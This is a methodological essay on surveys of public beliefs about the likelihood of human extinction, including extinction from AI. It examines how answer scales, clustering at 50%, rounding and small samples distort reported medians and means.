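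The two medians are less than one percentage point apart, and a newspaper would probably print both as "1% or less". The instability becomes serious only when someone compares two groups by ratio. With a new sample of the same public, "Experts think extinction 100 times as likely as the public does" could become "one thousandth as likely".

In early 2013, Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, with quotas for age, sex and region, for *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015). They asked how likely it was that humans would be wiped out in the next 100 years. Respondents answered on an 11-point Juster scale, which comes from research on consumers' buying intentions. Its lowest option was "No chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" and the next was "Very slight possibility (1 in 10)". Anyone who thought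 extinction impossible therefore had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1%, and anyone who put it at 4% had to choose between 1% and 10%.

Across the four countries, the mean estimate was about 25%, with 24% of people putting the chance at 50% or more and 10% putting it at 70% or more. In the US, 30% chose 50% or more, compared with 13% of the Americans who in 2018 typed a percentage for the same period. The phrase "wiped out" cannot explain the difference, because the 2018 study tested that wording.

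The labels on the answer list may explain some of the gap between the surveys. On this scale a "slight possibility" is 2 in 10, and a "fairly good possibility" is 5 in 10. Someone who reads the words and ignores the odds could be recorded at 20% for an event she considers only slightly possible. But the surveys were five years apart, and Randle and Eckersley's quota sample was very different from the Mechanical Turk workers in the other survey, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the list.

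Greenberg's results suggest that a list can affect one end of the distribution without affecting the other. His list had many tiny options, which gave people who thought extinction very unlikely a way to say so, and at least one of his samples had a median far below 1%. But the list did not remove the right tail. His means of 11–18% were higher than the 8% from typed answers to the same 50-year question, and his share of people at 50% or more was two to three times as large.

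### The same median with a different mean

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, several of which asked people for a percentage chance of extinction. The American respondents came from Prolific, which also supplied the June 2023 sample, and the Chinese respondents came from Lucid, a similar service. The table compares the results with the 100-year figures from 2018. The last column gives the standard error, which indicates how far a sample's mean is likely to be from the population's mean because of chance in who takes part. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents.

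| Sample | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Answers below 1% | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, July 2018 | 395 | 5% | 16% | 23 | 24% | 1.2 |
| US, July 2022 | 185 | 5% | 20.1% | 26.7 | 26.5% | 2.0 |
| China, February 2023 | 143 | 15% | 22.5% | 22.8 | 24.5% | 1.9 |
| US, March 2024 | 251 | 5% | 15.4% | 20.6 | 23.3% | 1.3 |

In their article, Coleman and colleagues report the share of people who answered 1% or more, but not separate counts for 0 or 50. The remainder includes all the zeros, so at most 26.5% of the 2022 sample and 23.3% of the 2024 sample answered 0. These figures are close to the 24% of people in 2018 who gave a 100-year answer below 1%, most of whom typed 0. The three American samples, which span six years, thus agree quite well about the low end of the distribution.

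Both studies also found a median of 5%. But the mean fell by 4.7 points, or nearly a quarter, between the 2022 and 2024 samples. That fall could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 2.0² + 1.3², or about 2.4 points, so the fall is almost exactly two standard errors. If opinion had not changed, two samples of these sizes would differ by at least that much about one time in twenty.

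That is unusual enough that the difference could be real. One possible explanation is that the 2024 question defined extinction to mean "no human being will ever live anymore", and respondents had just been asked how bad extinction would be. Worry may also have declined, though that would be odd when talk of extinction from AI was spreading. The samples are too small to draw firm conclusions from the fall in the mean.

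In a small sample, a few people can produce such a change. If ten of the 185 respondents in 2022 had said 5% instead of 90%, the mean would have been about 4.6 points lower, close to the 2024 figure.

The median is steady partly because of heaping. In an invented population where 42% would answer less than 5, 15% exactly 5 and 43% more than 5, the median of a sample of 185 people would be exactly 5 about nineteen times in twenty. It would move only if the share below 5 rose by eight points or the share above 5 rose by seven. Two medians of 5% are therefore weaker evidence that opinion stayed the same than they appear to be.

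The median was higher than 5% in a March 2023 experiment that Coleman and colleagues ran with 568 Americans, again on Prolific. The control group, which received no training, gave a median of 12% and a mean of 24.1% for the chance of extinction this century. The question named nuclear war, an asteroid impact, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic as examples, which may have reminded people of dangers they would not have thought of themselves. Coleman and colleagues recommend that future work compare general questions with questions about specific causes. The abstract of the accepted manuscript, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, mentions only the 5%, as the "U.S. median", which makes the figure look more settled than it is.

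Before giving an estimate, people in the other half of the experiment spent 10–15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption. Their median for extinction was 5% and their mean was 15.2%, about nine points lower than without the training. The training included no information about how likely extinction was. It may have made people more careful with probabilities, or the examples of unlikely disasters may have drawn their answers downwards. Either way, such a drop after a short lesson suggests that many of the higher answers were not firmly held.

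The Chinese sample shows the reverse of the American pattern. Its median is three times that of the 2022 American sample, but the means are close (22.5% and 20.1%). The share of answers below 1% was also about the same, so the Chinese respondents must have given more middling answers and fewer very high ones. Coleman and colleagues compared the two sets of answers by rank and found no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.10).

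Inattention may also have raised the Chinese median. Of the 202 people recruited in China, 59 (29%) failed the attention check, compared with 7% of the Americans in 2022. With so many failing, other inattentive people probably passed by luck, and random answers between 0 and 100 would raise a low median.

Larger samples would remove much of the uncertainty about the mean. With a standard deviation of 26.7, a survey needs about 685 respondents for a 95% margin of error of two points, and about 2,700 for one point. The American research institute ORI calls the existing literature "scanty" and is planning nationally representative surveys on human extinction and the catastrophes that might cause it. ORI's *The End of the World* gives April 2028 as the project's end date.

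## Why people answer 50: experiments on "fifty-fifty"

By the late 1990s, several surveys asking people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, had found an odd cluster of answers at exactly 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies that traced the cluster to the response format. It appeared when people had to come up with a percentage themselves and vanished when they could choose from a scale with marked options.

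The researchers concluded that some people write 50 because they think of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which in ordinary speech often means "I have no idea". A marked scale keeps people thinking in numbers. Someone who believed the chance was 50% would have had no obvious reason to answer differently on such a scale, so the surplus 50s can't have reflected firm beliefs. The answers that replaced them weren't necessarily better, though. Respondents can take a row of options as a hint about which answers are normal, and those with no idea may have settled on a different number.

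In *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000) studied who answers 50 and when, using a large sample of adolescents and adults. People answered 50 less often when asked what percentage of a population an event would affect than when asked about the risk to one individual. Children, less educated adults and people with weaker number skills answered 50 more often, as did people asked about events they felt they had little control over.

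Most of this applies to extinction from AI. Few people can feel that they control whether it happens, and a national sample includes many adults who rarely use percentages. The finding about children matters less, since the polls sample adults. Asking about a population does not help, because there is only one humanity. Pollsters could ask people to imagine 100 worlds like ours and say how many would end, but that may be harder to answer than the original question.

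People may also be more likely to answer 50 when the deadline is distant. In *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, older people in India estimated their chances of surviving for one, five and ten years. Answers clustered at 50%, which the paper interprets as uncertainty that grows with the time horizon. In the 2018 survey on extinction from any cause, the share of people who answered 50 or more also rose with the horizon, while their confidence in their answers fell. Some of that rise may therefore reflect growing uncertainty rather than a belief that the danger accumulates.

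### Asking people what they meant

The US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans aged 50 and over, asks many probability questions, including one about the chance of living to a certain age. *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2012) reports that 15% of the answers to the survey's probability questions in 1998 were 50. Answers of 50 were common even where they were implausible. In 2002 the survey asked people aged 85 to 89 for their chance of reaching 100, and among respondents over 84, 16% of the answers were 50.

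In later rounds, people who answered 50 to the survival question were asked whether they thought they were about as likely to die before the stated age as to reach it, or were "just unsure about the chances". About two thirds chose "just unsure", so at most about a third meant equal chances.

Only people who had answered 50 got the follow-up, so it cannot show whether those who said 10 or 80 were surer. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, put a similar question to everyone. Their 1,020 respondents estimated their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then said whether each number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. Respondents chose "don't know" more often for answers of 50 than for other answers. The "don't know" estimates were also less closely related to respondents' age, illnesses and visits to specialists, so they contained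 less information about health.

Other evidence suggests the link between 50 and ignorance is weaker. Hudomiet and Willis cite a survey in which Manski and Molinari asked people what range of probabilities they had in mind when they answered. About half said their answer was exact, and the others gave ranges averaging 18 percentage points. If 50 usually meant "it could be anything", people who answered 50 should have reported much wider ranges than the rest, but the data showed no strong pattern of that kind.

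The follow-up question also relies on a distinction between being unsure and believing the chances are equal. A person who knows nothing about an event might see no reason to favour either outcome and sincerely put the chance at 50%. Her answer would still be a belief of a sort, though a poorly reasoned one in the case of extinction, since the same argument would give a 50% chance of extinction by next week.

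### Rounding as a rival explanation

Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, argue that most 50s in the same American study have a more ordinary cause. They used four questions that the study asked the same people seven times over 12 years, about the chances of receiving an inheritance, leaving a bequest of at least $10,000, working full-time past 62, and developing a health problem that limits work.

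Some people round so coarsely that they only answer 0, 50 or 100. They say 50 when their belief is between 25% and 75%, and 0 or 100 otherwise. The numbers of zeros and hundreds therefore limit how many 50s rounding can explain. Rounding could account for almost all of the 50s on three of the four questions, but the health question had far too many 50s for its zeros and hundreds. A later version of the paper, *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions*, covered six questions and found that 50s unrelated to any probability mattered for some of them. The estimated distribution of beliefs changed little when the analysis allowed for rounding, these 50s and refusals to answer.

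Which explanation is right matters a good deal for extinction, because a person who rounds to 50 thinks the chance is at least 25% and belongs in the worried half of the population, while a person who writes 50 because they have no idea may have no view at all. Questions about inheritances and retirement are a doubtful guide here, because people know a lot about their own finances and many of them really do have a middling chance of such events. Questions about breast cancer deaths are a closer parallel, because most respondents would probably give a low number if they had to think of one. I expect "no idea" to explain more of the 50s about extinction than of those about bequests, but that is a guess from analogy.

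### Removing the surplus

The simplest correction is to delete every 50. In the invented sample of ten answers, this lowers the median from 7.5 to 3 and the mean from 22.7 to 15.9. The median falls by more than half because both deleted answers were above it, so the midpoint of the list shifts down to between 1 and 5.

Deletion throws out anyone who meant 50. It also treats the people who were unsure as if they would otherwise have answered like everyone else, when they might have leaned one way:

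| Treatment of the two 50s | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 7.5 | 22.7 |
| Delete one | 5 | 19.7 |
| Delete both | 3 | 15.9 |
| Replace both with 1 | 1 | 12.9 |
| Replace both with 20 | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| Replace both with 80 | 7.5 | 28.7 |

Unsure respondents differ systematically from the rest of the public. Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that people with less education and weaker number skills used 50 more often because they were more likely not to know the chances. If such people also worry more about AI, deleting their answers removes real worry along with the noise. After deleting them, a pollster who had weighted the sample to match the population would have to weight it again.

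Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, offer a less drastic correction for surveys that have already collected typed answers. They present two procedures. In both, the analyst infers how many people would have answered 50 on a marked numerical scale, treats any 50s beyond that number as surplus, and redistributes the surplus over other values.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people type 50 and the other 800 average 10%, so the overall mean is 18%. If a marked scale would have drawn only 80 answers of 50, the surplus is 120. The simplest correction is to spread the surplus across the other values in proportion to their counts, which multiplies each count by 920/800, or 1.15. If 300 people had typed 0, the corrected count would be 345. With 80 answers left at 50, the overall mean falls to 13.2%.

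This arithmetic requires a believable figure for the marked scale, and one borrowed from questions about illness may not suit extinction. Spreading the surplus in proportion also assumes, as deletion does, that unsure people would have answered like the rest. Because the correction applies to the whole distribution, analysts cannot use it to tell which individuals meant 50.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues checked the procedures against some of their own earlier data, then applied them to experts' judgements about groundwater pollution and its cleanup with living organisms. They evidently thought experts could be affected too. This matters for AI because the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares used as a model for their own question also let respondents enter any number.

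Correcting only the 50s could make the mean too low, because people who answer 0 may be uncertain too. In Hudomiet and Willis's model, a person has a range of possible probabilities in mind and reports the most plausible one. She answers 50 if the range is so vague that no single value stands out. Suppose she thinks the chance of extinction could be anything from 0 to 30%, with 0 the most plausible and higher values steadily less plausible. She will answer 0, although the average weighted by plausibility is 10%. When Hudomiet and Willis compared survival estimates with actual deaths, this model did better for very low and very high probabilities than one that treated each answer as the weighted average.

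In the 2018 survey, at most 6% of respondents typed 50 for the chance of extinction within 50 years. Deleting their answers would lower the mean from 8% to about 5% and leave the median at 1%. For extinction within 500 years, at most 12% typed 50, and deleting their answers would lower the mean only from 29% to about 26%, because many other people gave high answers.

### Shading towards the middle

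Uncertainty can also raise an average without producing a cluster at 50. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) measured how unsure people were of their own answers in a series of online experiments. In one, a computer chose between two bags of red and blue balls and drew one or more balls from the chosen bag. The 500 participants knew what each bag contained and how likely the computer was to choose it. They stated the percentage chance that the balls came from the first bag, then said how certain they were that their answer was within one percentage point of the best possible answer.

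This problem has a correct answer, so Enke and Graeber could measure the errors. The more confident participants came fairly close to it. The less confident ones gave answers nearer to 50, overestimating small probabilities and underestimating large ones. A thousand participants also forecast the chance that an investment in American shares would be worth less than a given amount a year later. Compared with the historical record, the less confident ones again gave answers too close to 50.

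When Enke and Graeber made the task harder by writing the probabilities as sums to work out, participants became less sure and their answers moved further towards the middle. This suggests that confidence is not just a marker for some other trait, such as ability. Graduates were about as unsure as everyone else, which suggests that shading answers towards the middle is not confined to the groups that answer 50 most often. Carelessness alone doesn't explain it either, since comprehension and attention checks had already removed more than half of the would-be participants.

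Enke and Graeber describe the process with a weighted average:

answer = *λs* + (1 − *λ*)*d*

Here *s* is the number a person reaches by her own thinking, *d* is a default somewhere in the middle, and *λ* is the weight she gives to *s*, which is smaller the less sure she is. If *s* is 2%, *d* is 50% and *λ* is 0.8, she will answer 1.6 + 10, or 11.6%. If *λ* is 0, she will answer 50%, so the "fifty-fifty" response is the extreme case of the same process.

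For a rare event, even mild shading makes a large difference. The table compares it with the behaviour in the earlier experiments, for an invented population in which everyone's own thinking suggests 2%:

| What people do | Mean | Median | Share answering exactly 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers 2% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| One fifth answer 50 and the rest 2% | 11.6% | 2% | 20% |
| Everyone moves one fifth of the way to 50 | 11.6% | 11.6% | 0% |

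The median protects well against a minority who type 50, but not at all if most people shift their answers toward 50. Deleting the 50s doesn't help in that case either, because the shifted answers aren't 50s.

Not everyone shades their answers toward 50. If everyone moved a fifth of the way there, nobody would answer below 10%, but a third of the 2018 sample typed 0 as their estimate for the next 50 years. This fits the bag experiment, in which participants were more confident when the correct answer was close to 0 or 100. Shading probably has more effect on people who answer 5, 10 or 20, and many of those answers are close to the median in the extinction polls.

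The default also need not be 50%, because Enke and Graeber assume only that it lies somewhere in the middle. With a default of 20%, the person in the example would answer 5.6% instead of 11.6%.

### Untested on extinction from AI

No published survey appears to have asked people who gave AI a 50% chance of causing extinction whether they were just unsure. Nor does any appear to have compared typed answers to that question with answers on a marked scale, or to have used Enke and Graeber's measure of uncertainty.

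*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* told its respondents that 50% means an event is "equally likely as unlikely" to occur, which should discourage people from using it to mean "no idea". Measuring how well this instruction works would require a comparison group that did not see it. In the Harvard survey, the 40–60% range was a natural choice for anyone thinking "fifty-fifty". Kestin and Soares also collected confidence ratings, which could show whether people who chose that range were less sure than the other respondents.

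Until someone runs such a test on a national sample, any estimate of the effect's size depends on assumptions. If 15% of the June 2023 respondents answered 50, as in the Health and Retirement Study, and two thirds of those were just unsure, removing the unsure ones would lower the mean from 26% to about 23%. The median would fall to the answer 45% of the way up the original list, probably a little under 15%. Shading answers towards 50 could matter more. If the median respondent moved a tenth of the way towards 50 to reach 15%, she started at about 11%, or at about 6% if she moved a fifth of the way.

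## Rounding in large household surveys and what it hides

In surveys that ask for percentages, answers cluster at 50, and most other answers are multiples of 10 or 5. People also round when they aren't estimating probabilities. When people scored their own health on a scale running up to 100, 89% chose a number ending in 0 and another 9% chose one ending in 5, according to *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*.

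The best evidence on percentages comes from the Health and Retirement Study, the survey of older Americans that asked people what they meant by an answer of 50. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) showed that respondents differ in how coarsely they round, and proposed a way to account for this. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations in the Health and Retirement Study* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) extended the work to seven waves between 2002 and 2014, each with 16,000 to 20,400 respondents.

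### How finely people answer

Giustinelli and colleagues sorted respondents by the least rounded number they gave in each wave. The table shows the 17,191 respondents from 2006, sorted first using all 38 questions and then only the 12 asked in every wave. Many questions applied only to some people, so the average respondent answered about 21 of the 38.

| Finest answer a person gave | All 38 questions | 12 questions |
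|---|---|---|
| No answers at all | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Only 0 or 100 | 1.9% | 7.2% |
| Only 0, 50 or 100 | 2.3% | 7.7% |
| Another multiple of 10 | 26.3% | 40.9% |
| A multiple of 5 such as 15 or 65 | 51.3% | 33.6% |
| A number from 1 to 4 or 96 to 99 | 11.7% | 6.5% |
| Any other number, such as 7 or 23 | 3.9% | 1.4% |

Across all the questions, only about one person in six used a number that was not a multiple of 5. Individual answers are rounded even more often than this suggests, because one less rounded answer is enough to put a person in a finer group. The chance of an American economic depression within ten years is a fair comparison for extinction, since respondents can do nothing about either. Interviewers asked about it roughly 50,700 times, and the answer was exactly 50 in 23% of cases and not a multiple of 5 in 1.2%.

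People round more finely near 0 and 100 than in the middle. Giustinelli and colleagues pooled the seven waves, with an average of 107 answers per person, and compared rounding in the tails (0 to 24 and 76 to 100) with rounding in the centre. Depending on the subject of the questions, between 40% and 61% of about 28,000 respondents rounded more finely in the tails, and only 3% to 7% rounded more finely in the centre. Most of the others rounded equally in both.

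Part of that difference could be an artefact, since the rules for spotting a fine rounder are slightly easier to meet in the tails. But it also appears in the raw answers. On the depression question, about 19% of the tail answers other than 0 and 100 were finer than a multiple of 10. In the centre, leaving out 25, 50 and 75, the share was 8%. (The numbers 25 and 75 are more popular than other multiples of 5 in the centre, perhaps because people think of "1 in 4" and "3 in 4".)

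People seem to give finer answers about extinction at the bottom of the scale than about anything in the household survey. In the 2018 survey on extinction from any cause, 19% of people typed exactly 1 for the next 50 years. In the American household survey, the question about large medical bills had the most answers that were not multiples of 5, at 7%. Extinction may seem less likely than a medical bill. How people answered probably matters too, because the 2018 respondents typed their numbers and the older Americans in the household survey told theirs to an interviewer. *Video in Survey Interviews* reports that more people gave at least one rounded number in live video interviews than in a web survey. People seem to use 1 as a round number when they judge extinction, much as they use 10 higher up the scale.

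Changing the response format may not remove the clusters of answers at round numbers. Maffioli and Mohanan (*Touching beliefs*, 2018) randomly assigned 300 people in rural India to state probabilities with either 20 beans or a touchscreen slider that could show any whole percentage. The slider produced slightly fewer answers at points such as 50, but the answers were otherwise very similar.

### Why people round

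Manski and Molinari suggested two reasons for rounding. Some people have a precise figure in mind and simplify it, as they might say "eight o'clock" at 7:58. Others have only a rough idea and choose a round number to show it.

Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, asked German households why they gave round numbers. In July 2024, 2,972 households spread 100 percentage points over ranges for the next year's inflation, and 92% of them used only multiples of 5. Of the 2,174 who then gave a main reason, 41% said the round numbers were their actual expectations, 24% wanted to simplify and 14% were uncertain. The households that cited uncertainty had spread their percentages no more widely than the others.

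These shares may not apply to estimates of extinction, because people tend to round numbers that must add up to 100, and they encounter inflation every time they shop. It would be surprising if 41% of the public "actually expected" a 10% chance of extinction in the same sense.

In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari found more vagueness in older Americans' estimates of their chance of developing dementia. They asked each person for a number, then asked whether it was exact. Those who said no could give a more precise figure or a range. Nearly half of the respondents had a range in mind, and almost a third of the rest had rounded. The questions may explain the contrast with the German 14%, since a person with only a rough idea can still say that she rounded mainly to keep the answer simple.

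The dementia study also gives a reason to doubt that rounding errors cancel out. The 2022 version of *Precise or imprecise probabilities?* reports that people's first answers tended to overstate small probabilities and understate large ones. If the same happens with extinction estimates, the low ones are too high on average.

### From a person's habit to an interval

In Manski and Molinari's method, the analyst uses all of a person's answers to infer how coarsely she rounds, then replaces each answer with the interval of beliefs she could have rounded to it.

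Ying (2017), in a thesis also called *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, sets out the 2010 rules and repeats the analysis. If a person uses only 0 and 100, the analyst reads each answer as anything within 50 points of it. The margin is 25 points if she uses only 0, 50 and 100, and 5 points if she uses only multiples of 10, with at least one besides those three. A single answer such as 15 or 65 reduces the margin to 2.5 points, because the analyst then assumes she rounds to the nearest 5. If she has used a number from 1 to 4 or from 96 to 99, the analyst treats her answers of 5 or less and 95 or more as exact. No interval extends below 0 or above 100.

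The range that an answer of 10 stands for therefore depends on how coarsely the person rounds. If their other answers are 20, 40 and 70, it stands for 5 to 15, but if they also answer 35, it stands for 7.5 to 12.5.

In 2018, Giustinelli and colleagues allowed a person's rounding to differ between the tails and the centre of the scale, and between questions about health, money and the economy. A person who answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 to four questions about money appears to round to the nearest 5 in the tails and the nearest 10 in the centre. They therefore treat her 5 as the range 2.5–7.5 and her 30 as the range 25–35.

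They also required at least two fine answers before treating anyone as a fine rounder. This was the cautious choice, because an interval that is too narrow may leave out the person's belief, while one that is too wide still contains it but makes the results less precise. It also made the intervals wider. In the 2014 answers about living to 75, about 43% of the intervals were 10 points wide, and 8% were 50 points wide.

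### Why one question is too few

The method needs many answers from each person. In the table above, the share of people who seemed to use only 0, 50 and 100 rose from 4% to 15% when the analysts looked at 12 questions instead of 38, because the same people had fewer chances to give a more finely rounded answer.

In Ying's figures for 6,713 people asked in 2006 about living to 75, 47% of the intervals were at most 5 points wide when the analysis used only people's answers about health. The share rose to 77% when it used their answers on every subject.

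Most polls on extinction from AI ask for only one probability. The 2018 rules require at least two answers to assign a rounding habit, so they would turn every answer in such a poll into the interval 0–100%. The 2010 rules would still produce intervals, but the results would be odd. Someone whose only answer was 0 would be treated as using only 0 and 100, so their belief could be anything up to 50%, while someone who answered 1 would be treated as meaning exactly 1%.

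Giustinelli and colleagues found finer rounding among people with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests, and coarser rounding among people over 80. They suggest that such patterns may help researchers whose surveys have few questions, as a pollster's might, but the patterns are too weak to determine how any one person rounds. For a white woman in her fifties with a bachelor's degree and an average cognitive score, their model gives a 37% chance that she rounds to tens throughout on economic questions, and a 22% chance that she rounds to fives in the tails and tens in the centre.

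Rounding habits also differ between countries. Ying compared Americans and Europeans aged 50 and over on equal numbers of questions. For about two thirds of the Europeans, the most precise answer they gave was a multiple of 10 other than 50 and 100, compared with about 40% of the Americans.

A pollster could instead ask a few more probability questions in the same survey, preferably about other unlikely events, or ask respondents whether their number was exact, as the dementia study did. Asking whether the number was exact seems better for extinction because it does not assume that people round their extinction estimates the way they round other estimates.

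### Bounds on the ten answers

Without such information, the analyst has to assume an interval for each answer. In the invented sample from the start (0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 50 and 90), the analyst might take 0 to stand for 0–0.5, 1 for 0.5–1.5, 5 for 2.5–7.5, 10 for 5–15, 20 for 15–25 and 90 for 85–95. An answer of 50 would stand for 45–55 if the respondent was rounding in the ordinary way, but it could stand for anything from 0 to 100 if the respondent only meant "unsure".

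To find the lowest possible mean and median, replace every answer with the bottom of its interval. To find the highest, use the top.

| Treatment of the answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | 7.5 | 22.7 |
| Intervals above, with 50 as 45–55 | 3.75–11.25 | 19.9–25.7 |
| Intervals above, with 50 as 0–100 | 0.5–11.25 | 10.9–34.7 |
| 2010 rules, one answer per person | 3.75–37.5 | 16.0–39.5 |
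| 2018 rules, one answer per person | 0–100 | 0–100 |

If the two answers of 50% can stand for any probability, the mean has a range of 23.8 percentage points, 20 of which come from those two answers.

Their effect on the median is lopsided. If both people really believed 0, the ranked list would begin 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, so the median would be 0.5. If both believed 100, the median would be no higher than if they believed 55, because either figure keeps them in the upper half.

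Under the 2010 rules, each answer of 0 could stand for as much as 50, which raises the upper limit of the median to 37.5. The rules were designed for questions about retirement and inheritance, and they work badly for a question that many people answer with 0 and each person answers only once.

Unlike confidence intervals, these limits would stay the same even if ten thousand people had answered in the same proportions, because a larger sample doesn't reveal what each person meant.

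The limits describe the worst cases, in which everyone rounded in the same direction. If the errors were random and independent, and 50 meant 45–55, the mean would typically be off by only about 0.7 points, and by less in a larger sample. I doubt the errors are random and independent, given the evidence from dementia that people overstate small chances. Some beliefs may also lie outside their intervals. If 1 can stand for any tiny chance, the two people who said 1 might believe 0.001%, and in the most cautious treatment the lower limit of the median drops from 0.5 to almost 0.

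The median can be less uncertain in real data than in the invented sample. Only 6% of people in the 2018 survey put the chance of extinction within 50 years at 50% or more. Even if all of them really believed the chance was 0, the median would be between 0.5% and 1.5%, using the same intervals for the smaller answers.

### The jumping median

Because answers heap on round numbers, the sample median is usually one of them, and a tiny change in opinion can move it to the next.

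In a hypothetical population, 35% of people answer less than 5, 16% answer exactly 5, 14% answer exactly 10 and 35% answer more than 10. The median is 5, because 51% answer 5 or less. If 2% of the population then revise their belief from 7.4% to 7.6% and round to the nearest 5, their answers change from 5 to 10. Only 49% now answer 5 or less, so the median doubles to 10, although the average belief has risen by just 0.004 percentage points.

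Random sampling alone can have the same effect. Before anyone changed their mind, a random sample of 1,000 people from this population would have had about a one-in-four chance of having a median of 10.

Ordinary confidence intervals can miss the jumps that rounding can cause in the median. One common formula for the error of a median treats the answers as a smooth curve and uses their density near the middle. If the answers at 5% and 10% are spread evenly between 2.5% and 12.5%, the formula gives a 95% margin of about one percentage point. A pollster would then report a median of 5%, plus or minus 1 point, even though an identical survey might well produce a median of 10%.

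An interval based on ranks avoids that mistake. In a sample of 1,000, it runs from roughly the 469th answer to the 531st, which here would usually be 5 and 10. But it can also look far too precise. In the earlier example, with 42% of answers below 5, 15% at exactly 5 and 43% above, both answers would usually be 5, so the interval would have no width, although the median belief could lie anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%.

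A survey's median can rise from 5 to 10 without a comparable rise in worry, so the share of people who answered 5 or less is also worth checking. In the example, that share fell only from 51% to 49%.

### Small percentages

Rounding that does little harm near 40% can be large in proportion near 1%, even though people use finer numbers at the bottom of the scale:

| Answer | Rounded to the nearest | Beliefs it could stand for | Highest divided by lowest |
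|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 35–45 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5–15 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5–7.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5–1.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0–0.5 | No limit |

Rounding can hide larger relative differences when estimates are low. Two people who answer 40% can differ by 10 percentage points and still broadly agree. People who answer 1% can differ by only one point, but one may think extinction is three times as likely as another does, and people who answer 0% may differ by a factor of a thousand.

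Rounding errors matter most when someone compares figures by ratio. If everyone's estimate rose from 0.6% to 1.2%, and everyone rounded to the nearest whole percent, the perceived risk would double but every answer would still be 1%.

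## The 2022 forecasting tournament's public survey: 2% or 1 in 30 million

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Alongside the tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. When it asked them again for the same chance in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. The institute presented the working paper containing these results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

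Williams, who wrote up part of the tournament with the institute, describes the graduates as largely from the UK and the US. They came from Prolific, like the respondents to several of the surveys above, and answered some of the tournament's own questions. The tournament's question about AI counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction, according to Hadshar. (Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in the tournament, while Hadshar has the numbers the other way round. Williams must be right, because Hadshar also lists 88 superforecasters who answered the question about AI.)

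The graduates' median for extinction from any cause was 5%, the same as in the American samples of 2018, 2022 and 2024. Their figure for AI, 2%, was lower, as it must be, since extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI. When the two figures came from different polls, the one for AI was higher. The 2% is also far below the 15% of June 2023, probably for several reasons. The 2022 respondents all had degrees, and people with less education are more likely to answer 50%. The graduates also answered before ChatGPT and the CAIS statement came out. Estimating AI alongside other dangers may have reminded them that it was only one of several.

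Both medians fell between the superforecasters' median (0.38% for AI) and the experts' (3% for AI). In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director joked that it could have just asked random people on the internet.

The graduates also gave estimates for earlier dates:

| Cause of extinction | Median by 2030 | Median by 2050 | Median by 2100 |
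|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 1% | 2% |

If the risk from AI were the same every year, 2% by 2100 would imply about 0.7% by 2050 and 0.2% by 2030. The 2050 median is close to the implied figure, but the 2030 median is about 200 times lower than it. Many respondents may have thought, reasonably in 2022, that AI could not become so dangerous within eight years. Heaping probably exaggerates the contrast, since the median can jump when a few respondents move between a group at 1% and a group near 0. For nuclear war, the median stayed at 1% for both earlier dates.

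At least half of the respondents answered 0.001% or less for 2030, so people could give very small answers as percentages. They gave such small answers for 2100 only after the question changed.

### The same people, asked for "1 in X"

The follow-up began with ten example events and their probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of human extinction by 2100.

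| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| Any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |

The figure of 1 in 30 million is for extinction caused by AI, though some later accounts give it as the figure for extinction from any cause. Karger and the working paper agree on which of the two numbers is for AI and which is for any cause.

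The AI median was 40% of the all-cause median in the first survey and 50% in the second, so the ratio hardly changed even though both medians collapsed. Respondents seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers. Surveys may therefore be a better guide to which risks people rank highest than to how likely people think each risk is.

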